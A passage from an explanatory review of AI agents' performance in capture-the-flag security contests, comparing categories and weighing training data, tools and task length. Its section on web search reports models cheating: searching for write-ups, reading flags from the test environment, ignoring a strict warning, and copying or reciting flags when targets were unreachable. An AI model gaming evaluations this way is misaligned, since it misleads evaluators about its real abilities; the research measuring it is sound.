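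Those descriptions don't suggest that difficult cryptography or memory corruption stopped the models. Again, the study cites no scoreboard. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax reports that the organisers had also planted misleading instruction files for coding agents. If the count of 27 solves is right, the files had little effect. According to cryptax, challenges cut off from any network work well against AI, which fits at least the console game.

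Scores for human teams have become unreliable too. In 2026, the university competition RITSEC banned teams from using AI to solve challenges. According to sylvie, who led its challenge design, organisers disqualified over 100 of about 800 teams, including all but eight of the 36 that entered from CTFtime's top 50. Anthropic staff ran one of the disqualified teams, by sylvie's account, and someone at the company later promised new guardrails. Where organisers check less carefully, the "human" teams that AI is compared with may be using AI without declaring it.

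At the easier BSidesSF competition, agents needed very little help. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge, whereas in 2025 only the winner came close. The top ten had fully automated their solving. The company's player gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line prompt and occasionally steered it. Claude Code and Codex could solve every challenge except a few that involved searching public sources. They solved binary exploitation challenges that the player thinks would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

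### Why binary exploitation held out and then gave way

An exploit usually depends on facts that exist only while the program is running, such as where data sits in memory. A person finds these by pausing the program in a debugger, looking at its memory, changing the attack and running it again. Early models could write an attack script but couldn't see why it had crashed. Macaulay and colleagues argue that this, together with unreadable compiled code and odd formats, kept pwn challenges hard for models until agents could run decompilers and debuggers themselves. EnIGMA's small gain in pwn on the NYU challenges is consistent with this argument.

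The models were also limited by how much text they could hold in context. Debuggers print a lot of text, and 0ca suspects that this output filled the models' context and caused some of the trouble with pwn at Neurogrid. Claude had a similar problem in one of the defensive contests, where a server played an animated aquarium made of text characters whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's context until it lost track of the fact that it was trying to log in.

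Early models had context windows of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, while some models in early 2026 had windows of nearly a million. Players noticed a sudden improvement around January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues think the larger context windows explain it better than any single model release does. That is plausible, but the timing can't confirm it, because Claude Opus 4.6 also came out in February, and a new model can have better reasoning as well as a larger context window.

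The study also argues that challenge designers can't restore the old protection by removing names from a program, obfuscating it or making it very large, because these changes mostly make the challenge harder for people. The SRE-Bench results contradict this for most models, since protections were a serious obstacle for them, as was length for GPT-5.5. The argument holds much better for GPT-6 Astra.

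### Agents alone on recent pwn challenges

Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026), in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, tested agents working without human help on 28 pwn challenges. The challenges came from 11 competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026, after the models' training data ended. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6, and Codex ran GPT-5.3. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, each limited to an hour. The researchers generated a random flag for each challenge and discarded runs in which an agent looked up a published solution.

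In the table, each pair gives the result for Claude Code first and Codex second.

| Target | Challenges | Found the bug | Learned a memory address | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, without heap exploitation | 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Ordinary programs, with heap exploitation | 7 | 6, 6 | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Kernels | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| JavaScript engines | 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
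| Escapes from virtual machines | 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Total | 28 | 27, 26 | 15, 18 | 11, 16 |

Claude Code solved 39% of the challenges and Codex 57%. Both found the bug almost every time, but most failures came at the next major step, making the program reveal a memory address. An attacker usually needs an address before taking control because modern systems load programs at random locations in memory. Claude Code got past this step in only 4 of its 17 failures and Codex in 2 of its 12.

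Agents often tried to take control of a program without first learning a valid address to send it to. In one challenge, Codex gained control over what the program would run next but had no such address, so the program crashed. Codex had to restart its attack and ran out of time. In heap challenges, triggering the bug can damage the records a program uses to manage its memory, and later steps then fail for reasons that are hard to see. Claude Code kept repeating one such attack without recognising the damage.

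The agents could solve more challenges than they did within the one-hour limit. When Fujiwara and colleagues gave them two hours on the challenges they had failed, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. The agents would probably have solved a few of these on a fresh attempt even without the extra time. But the gains are large, whereas Claude solved only two more challenges in two days at Airbnb's contest.

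The researchers also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts on eight of the hardest challenges, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. An agent that remembers why its last attack failed can avoid repeating it. Human teammates also keep track of failed attacks during a competition, which may partly explain why teams at DiceCTF appear to have done better than these agents did alone.

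Codex's 23 solves out of 28 support the view that by spring 2026 agents could solve most pwn challenges, even working alone, if they had enough time. The heap results fit the Warwick map less well. In the standard test, one agent solved none of the seven heap challenges and the other solved two. Some of these were probably harder than the "standard" heap challenges that Macaulay and colleagues say agents solve reliably. Kernel challenges were not especially hard for the agents, so the DiceCTF kernel challenge may have gone unsolved because it was the hardest in the set rather than because it involved a kernel.

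### Are heavily researched targets easier?

Macaulay and colleagues found models unexpectedly strong at exploiting browsers, which human players consider among the hardest targets. They attribute this to the amount of public research on browsers that models learn from. On this view, browsers attract research because they are difficult targets and matter to many people. Companies fund work on their security, and researchers publish bugs, techniques and detailed explanations.

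If the argument is right, models should do relatively well on browsers and badly on obscure systems. Fujiwara and colleagues' results go against the first prediction. In their one-hour test, neither agent solved any of the three challenges on JavaScript engines, the part of a browser that runs a web page's code, while at least one agent solved a challenge of every other type. With only three challenges, though, the true solve rate for either agent could be as high as 56%. The agents may also have solved some of the three in two hours, because Fujiwara and colleagues mention only heap and kernel challenges among those still unsolved.

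Anthropic's Firefox test is also a problem for the argument, because Opus 4.6 did badly on it and only later models did well. A lot of browser research was already public when Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, so published research clearly wasn't enough by itself, though it may have been necessary for the later models' success.

juhyun167 (2026), in *[DawgCTF 2026] Warmth*, describes a challenge on the kernel of OmniOS, an obscure operating system descended from Unix. juhyun167 knew of no earlier competition challenge on that kind of kernel, yet found Claude Code effective for writing and debugging the exploit. This is one case, and a person set up the debugging environment and directed the work. The organisers had supplied the source code of the vulnerable part.

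Players from the team Organizers gave Include Security a view closer to the Warwick one, saying that models struggle with the inner workings of poorly documented software, and even more when the documentation contradicts the code. Lack of documentation may well slow models down, but no one has yet compared equally difficult challenges on well-known and obscure targets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

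### New mathematics in cryptography

Older models did badly on the cryptography challenges in the NYU set, but Macaulay and colleagues now describe cryptography as the first category that agents solved. Its challenges are readable and easy for an agent to test on its own machine. Many are variations on a published attack, so the solver has to recognise the attack and adapt it to the challenge.

The study makes an exception for challenges that need new mathematics. It reports that models invent false results or go round in circles on these challenges, because they recombine patterns from their training data and can't produce truly new mathematical ideas. It lists advanced lattice-based cryptography among the areas where models still fail.

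*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) contradicts the general claim. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

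Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness, so the model can't have copied the attack from a write-up. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack strongly suggests that models can do more than recombine what others have published.

The result doesn't show that an agent can do the same in a competition. Mythos Preview had a researcher's help and took 60 hours, while the whole DiceCTF qualifier lasted 24. The work also cost about $100,000 in usage. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent around $8,000 on models at one event, which they treat as a striking sum. Most teams may therefore still be unable to solve a challenge that needs original mathematics over a weekend, even though a model can solve such problems with more time and money.

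Even this narrower limit may have been weakening before the Warwick study appeared. Include Security reports that in December 2025 agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, one of the hardest competitions, by themselves, but that agents alone still couldn't solve most challenges at events of that level. The report doesn't describe the hxp challenges, so they may have needed only clever use of known attacks rather than new mathematics.

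Players also disagree with the Warwick map about which cryptography is hardest for models. Macaulay and colleagues name lattices and isogenies, while Include Security says models have more trouble analyzing symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, because fewer write-ups exist.

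## How far training data, tools and task length explain the differences

Include Security attributes models' trouble with symmetric ciphers to a shortage of write-ups in their training data. People also explain differences between whole categories by training data, missing tools or the length of the tasks.

If training data is the main cause, models should do best in the categories with the most public write-ups. If tools are the main cause, an agent without a debugger should do badly in pwn and one without a browser should do badly in web, and each should improve once it gets the missing tool. If length is the main cause, agents should fail long challenges in every category, and should do badly in a category only when its challenges are long.

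The explanations overlap because training data and tools both affect how long a task takes. An attack that takes a person a day to work out may take a model minutes if its training data describes the attack, and a poor tool can make a task take longer.

### Whether more write-ups make a category easier

AI developers don't say how many write-ups their models were trained on, but the number of questions per category in Ji and colleagues' quiz roughly indicates how much players publish about each category. Ji and colleagues based the quiz on write-ups chosen from over 10,000 that players had published. The table compares the number of questions in each category with GPT-4 Turbo's score on the open-ended version of the quiz and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate on CTF-Dojo.

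| Category | Quiz questions | GPT-4 Turbo, quiz | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 638 | 52% | 41% |
| Binary exploitation | 459 | 50% | 15% |
| Miscellaneous | 332 | 57% | 47% |
| Forensics | 221 | 55% | 42% |
| Web | 218 | 47% | 62% |
| Reverse engineering | 128 | 49% | 41% |

Claude's solve rates don't fit the idea that write-ups explain the differences between categories. Its rate was lowest in pwn, although pwn and cryptography have the most questions, and its rate in cryptography was no higher than in reverse engineering, which has the fewest. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge barely varied between categories. It scored 50% in pwn and 52% overall, so models of that period don't seem to have known unusually little about pwn.

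The number of questions is a crude measure. Ji and colleagues dropped write-ups that contained images or links to outside material, which may have excluded many web and forensics write-ups. A write-up may also be less useful in pwn, where an attack has to fit one particular program, than in cryptography, where the same method often works on many challenges. Within pwn, there is little evidence so far that public research makes browsers easier targets.

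Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can change what a model learns and see which scores change. *unix-ctf* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on generated tasks about exploring a Linux file system, then tested it on the 100 beginner challenges in InterCode-CTF. The model solved 32 challenges after training, up from 23. In forensics, the category closest to the training tasks, it went from 1 to 6 of 15. It also solved three more reverse engineering challenges and one more in cryptography, while its general skills score did not change.

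This shows that training content can improve performance in one category more than in others, at least for a model that starts out weak. The result is small, though, and the total didn't rise at all when the researchers applied the reinforcement learning to a version of the model that had first learned from worked examples.

Training on write-ups also helps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that gained 13.1 percentage points across three CTF benchmarks after training on data made from write-ups. According to the survey, such gains may partly reflect familiarity with a competition's format if the training and test challenges come from the same events. An overall gain also doesn't show whether the categories with the most write-ups improved most.

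### Where 1,056 flags came from

A model could also have memorised the flags. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues present CTF-Abacus, a system that analyses the record of an attempt to determine how the agent got the flag. They used the D-CIPHER harness to run six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks.

In CTF-Abacus, two language models from different developers label the steps of each attempt. A solve is execution-backed if the record shows that the agent carried out an attack on the target to get the flag. When a flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, a person decided whether the agent had worked it out or remembered it. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 solves without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated"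 ones.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the target (execution-backed) | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found exposed, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

(The count of 770 is calculated from the percentage.)

The last three rows make up the 16% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposed flags outnumber recalled and looked-up ones by almost nine to one, so badly built challenges seem to inflate scores far more than recitation does. Some exposed flags may be legitimate, though, because reading the text inside a program can be the intended solution to an easy challenge.

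Only nine of the 1,056 flags were recalled from training. A model might have recalled a flag and then produced a convincing derivation for it, but even if all 115 derived flags were recalled, recall would account for only about 12% of the total. Benkraouda and colleagues showed that a model can recall some flags from the descriptions alone, but models apparently have little need to when they can work on the challenge itself.

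These results are much weaker evidence about whether models learned their techniques from write-ups. CTF-Abacus traces where the flag came from, not where the agent got the idea for the attack. A model that has read ten write-ups about RSA keys with two close primes might recognise the mistake in an eleventh challenge, write a script and decrypt the message. That solve would be execution-backed even though it depends on training data. The same would be true if the model had read a write-up of that very challenge and carried out the steps it remembered.

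Whether this counts as contamination depends on the question being asked. Human players also learn from write-ups, and applying a learned technique to a new challenge is a real skill. Recalling the steps for one old challenge is not, and results on old challenges can't show which of the two an agent did. For the same reason, the lower scores that Lee and colleagues found in live competitions could reflect either a lack of memorized solutions or harder challenges.

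Milner and colleagues break down the sources of the flags by benchmark, not by category, but they compare how agents worked in different categories. They sorted attempts by whether the agent advanced steadily from exploration to exploitation, advanced with setbacks, or made no net progress. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), this pattern's association was about 0.26 with category, 0.29 with benchmark and 0.08 with model. All six models therefore tended to work similarly on the same kind of challenge.

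The agents' exploitation steps were also much the same in every category except web. Whether the challenge involved a cipher or a compiled program, the agents mostly wrote and ran a script. In web challenges, the steps remained specific to web attacks. Better general programming skills could therefore raise scores in several categories at once, without new write-ups or security tools.

### Cheating when agents can search the web

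Looking up solutions is far more common when agents have a search tool. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) gave 22 models a search tool and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models solved the task in 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those solves (37%) involved cheating. Nearly all of the cheating was web search. Models sometimes also looked for the flag in their own test environment.

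Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a solution to the specific challenge, even if it found nothing, and any attempt to read the flag from the test environment, so their 37% is not the share of flags that were copied. Milner and colleagues instead asked where the flag came from. Their agents could reach the internet from the command line but had no search tool. These differences probably explain most of the gap between 37% and 1.6%.

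Kouremetis and colleagues also tested a strict warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows totals from their task-by-task results. A clean solve is a pass with no sign of cheating.

| Category | Tasks | Passes, no warning | Passes with cheating | Clean solves, no warning | Clean solves, strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 45/66 (68%) | 5 | 40 (61%) | 40 (61%) |
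| Cryptography | 13 | 112/286 (39%) | 49 | 63 (22%) | 87 (30%) |
| Web | 4 | 31/88 (35%) | 14 | 17 (19%) | 29 (33%) |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 22/66 (33%) | 10 | 12 (18%) | 18 (27%) |

Models cheated in about 45% of passes in cryptography, web and miscellaneous, but in only 11% in reverse engineering. The difference probably reflects task difficulty more than category. Four of the five cheated passes in reverse engineering came from its hardest task, where models cheated in 40% of passes. Five tasks that no model solved cleanly without the warning accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes.

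On web tasks, the models passed 31 times both with and without the warning, but clean passes rose from 17 without it to 29 with it. Cheating had therefore hardly raised the web score above what the models could achieve honestly. It did raise the cryptography score, since the models passed 112 times without the warning but had only 87 clean solves with it. Luck may have contributed to these changes, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and even when neither of two attempts involved cheating, the outcome differed 19% of the time.

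One cryptography task shows why a write-up can matter so much. The solver needs two different inputs for which a particular hash function gives the same output. The model Qwen 3.6 Plus failed to compute such a pair, then found a write-up containing a pair that two cryptographers had published. It used that pair even though it had been given the strict warning and its own earlier reasoning had ruled out reading the write-up.

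A model that searches for a write-up probably hasn't learned enough of it in training to solve the challenge. All 23 tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so their solutions had been online for years, but such exposure evidently doesn't give a model reliable knowledge of every challenge.

### Why Cybench scores range from 36% to nearly 100%

In the CTF-Abacus tests, the six models recovered a median of 36% of the Cybench flags, whereas Anthropic reported scores near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't check Opus's attempts for cheating.

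Cheating is unlikely to explain most of the difference. With a milder instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of Dreadnode's 23 tasks without cheating, in one attempt each, and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts per task for Opus 4.6, which also raises scores a lot.

The $3 cap in the CTF-Abacus tests cannot be the whole explanation either. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94% of its attempts on nearly the same tasks under Kassianik and colleagues' lower cap. D-CIPHER may have used up the budget faster, because its executors often reread the same files.

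The agents also couldn't reach some of the targets. In one Cybench web challenge, Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the server and saw no challenge service on the local network. It then copied the flag from a write-up in the organisers' public code repository. In an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. It called the challenge well known and stated the flag from memory.

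Milner and colleagues don't report how many targets were unreachable. Faults like these would hurt web and pwn most, because their flags are usually on a server. They can also make a missing target look like contamination, since both agents turned to an old solution only after failing to reach the real challenge.

Recovering a flag may be weak evidence that a model can solve tasks in that category. In the CTF-Abacus tests, all six models recovered the flag for robust-cbc, a Cybench cryptography task, but none carried out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. A scoreboard would still have counted the task as solved by every model. In Dreadnode's version, 65 attempts under three different prompts produced no clean solve.

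### Debuggers, server connections and better decompilers

The 2025 EnIGMA paper tests the effect of removing the agent's interactive debugger and server connection, and its title states that interactive tools "substantially assist" agents in finding vulnerabilities.

Two other comparisons give results by category. Ji and colleagues tested CTFAgent without its better tools and, separately, without its notes from write-ups. Lee and colleagues ran the same three models with EnIGMA and with D-CIPHER. D-CIPHER has a decompiler but, according to Udeshi and colleagues, no interactive tools. The table's CTFAgent columns combine solves on InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, which have 300 challenges in total.

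| Category | CTFAgent | Without better tools | Without notes | Three models, EnIGMA | Three models, D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation | 5 | 2 | 4 | 13/102 (13%) | 9/102 (9%) |
| Reverse engineering | 25 | 19 | 19 | 29/141 (21%) | 23/141 (16%) |
| Cryptography | 13 | 11 | 7 | 18/150 (12%) | 13/150 (9%) |
| Forensics | 12 | 6 | 7 | 3/42 (7%) | 1/42 (2%) |
| Miscellaneous | 34 | 29 | 33 | 18/60 (30%) | 14/60 (23%) |
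| Web | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8/45 (18%) | 8/45 (18%) |

The CTFAgent results fit both the tools and the training-data explanations. Without the tools, the agent lost three of its five pwn solves but only two of its 13 cryptography solves. Without the notes, it lost one pwn solve and six cryptography solves. Pwn seems to depend more on tools, and cryptography more on written knowledge. But the pwn numbers are tiny, and each version of the agent ran only once.

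The comparison between EnIGMA and D-CIPHER is weaker evidence that interactive tools help agents solve pwn challenges in particular. EnIGMA did better in every category except web, and its lead in pwn was no larger than its lead in reverse engineering. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so tools may not be the reason for the lead.

Interactive tools may help by letting an agent read a server's replies one at a time, which makes it less likely to get stuck waiting for a reply that never comes. EnIGMA stalled in 21% of its failed attempts, compared with 39% for D-CIPHER.

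Ji and colleagues conclude that the tools matter mainly when an agent is exploiting a flaw, but in their InterCode results the tools seem to have helped more with finding a valid approach, perhaps because they included a better decompiler. They counted the tasks where an agent found such an approach, whether or not it got the flag. The full agent found one for 82 tasks and solved 73. Without the tools, it found one for 69 and solved 61, so it solved about the same share of the tasks for which it had an approach. Without the notes, it found one for 76 but solved only 59, which suggests that the notes helped more with carrying out the approach.

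Having a tool does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. Zhuo and colleagues gave the debugger and connection commands from EnIGMA to the two open models in CTF-Dojo, but cautioned that the models might not use them regularly. The models still solved only 12% of the pwn challenges. Special tools may matter little on beginner tasks, since Turtayev and colleagues' plain agent solved 81 of 85.

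Missing tools are an even weaker explanation for the newest agents. When Claude Code and Codex failed the recent pwn challenges that Fujiwara and colleagues used, they had usually already found the bug. In web challenges, cross-site scripting, which once seemed to require a browser, is now among the vulnerability classes GPT-5.5 handles best.

### Length within and between categories

Length explained the category scores on Cybench in 2024 surprisingly well, although nobody has since published a time horizon for each category.

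Task length may also explain why results in the miscellaneous category vary so much. The agents did best in this category in the NYU tests by Lee and colleagues, but the 2024 models solved none of Cybench's four miscellaneous tasks, each of which took the fastest team at least 84 minutes. However, miscellaneous challenges have little in common, so the two sets may have tested different skills.

Giving agents more time is a more direct test. Claude Code and Codex solved many more of the recent pwn challenges when given a second hour. The older agents that Benkraouda and colleagues tested finished 85% of their successful reverse-engineering attempts in five minutes or less, and slightly larger budgets turned few failures into successes. Extra time probably helps only when an agent can keep making progress, as newer agents do more often.

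A challenge can be hard without being long. In the NYU tests, agents did worse on challenges from the finals than on those from qualifying rounds. If the finals were harder mainly because they took longer, more of the failed attempts should have run out of money. But that share was slightly lower in the finals, at 43% compared with 47% in qualifying rounds, and agents gave up in 26% of failed attempts, compared with 23%. The differences are small, but they suggest that agents sometimes ran out of ideas while they still had money left.

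### The evidence for each category

In the next table, "strong" means the same model did much better or worse in a direct comparison. "Weak" means the evidence is limited, indirect or mixed, and "missing" means nobody has made a useful comparison.

| Category | Training data | Tools | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Weak: few write-ups in the quiz sample, but high scores on small challenges | Weak: a missing browser explains some older failures | Weak: scores are low on attacks with several stages, but those targets are also larger |
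| Cryptography | Weak: notes and looked-up solutions help a lot, but neither is training | Weak: small losses without better tools | Weak: Cybench scores fit the number of short tasks |
| Binary exploitation | Weak: many write-ups, but low scores | Weak: two small comparisons favour interactive tools | Strong: a second hour brought many more solves |
| Reverse engineering | Weak: public code helped GPT-5.5, but on one kind of program | Weak: fewer solves without better tools | Strong: GPT-5.5 solved short programs but failed on most long ones |
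| Forensics | Weak: related training raised one model from 1 to 6 of 15 | Weak: half as many solves without better tools | Missing |
| Miscellaneous | Missing | Weak: small losses without better tools | Weak: good scores on the NYU set, none on long Cybench tasks |

Task length has the best support, but both "strong" entries concern differences within a category. They show that time and program size matter in pwn and reverse engineering, but not that agents would solve pwn challenges as often as web challenges if both were equally long.

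These factors may also interact. In the file-compressor tests by Spence and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had trouble only when a program was both long and unfamiliar, so neither length nor unfamiliarity alone explains the failures.

### An experiment that would separate the three

A good experiment would vary training data, tools and task length independently, using new challenges in every category. To vary training data, researchers could train several copies of the same open model on equal amounts of text, leaving pwn write-ups out of one copy's data, cryptography write-ups out of another's, and so on. If write-ups matter, each copy's solve rate should fall most in the category whose write-ups were left out.

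To test the effect of tools, each copy would attempt the same challenges with and without a debugger, a lasting server connection and a browser. To test the effect of length, each challenge would have a short and a long version, and skilled people would be timed solving both. The budget would have to be large enough that agents rarely reached it. Agents would have no access to public solutions, and a solve would count only if it was backed by execution or by a derivation that a person had checked.

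Altering existing challenges would take less work than writing new ones, but it can make the effects of memorisation and task length hard to separate. To defeat memorisation, *Capture the Flags* (2026) tests models on families of challenges whose code looks different but works the same way. Combining several changes also made the tasks longer, and the models used tools nearly twice as often, largely to find the important parts of the more complicated code.

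The results could go into an extended version of the curve that evaluators use for time horizons:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t) + c × W + d × T

p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. W is 1 if the model trained on write-ups for that category and 0 if it didn't, and T is 1 if the agent has the extra tools. The researchers would estimate a separate a and d for each category, because a debugger should help more in pwn than in cryptography. If a were about the same in every category, the three explanations would account for the differences between categories. If a were still lower for pwn, something else would be making pwn hard. A term combining W and t would test whether familiarity matters more on long tasks.

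The experiment would need many more challenges than most benchmarks have. Researchers comparing two separate groups of challenges would need about 93 in each group, or 186 per category, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the solve rate from 30% to 50%. Comparing tools would require fewer, because the same challenges can be used in both conditions.

A cheaper first step would be to test one current model on about 100 new pwn challenges, with and without a debugger, at budgets of $3 and $60 per attempt. If tools are the main obstacle, the debugger should help even at $3. If task length is the main obstacle, the larger budget should help even without the debugger. If neither makes much difference, the model probably lacks the knowledge or skill, and the more expensive training experiment would be worth running.
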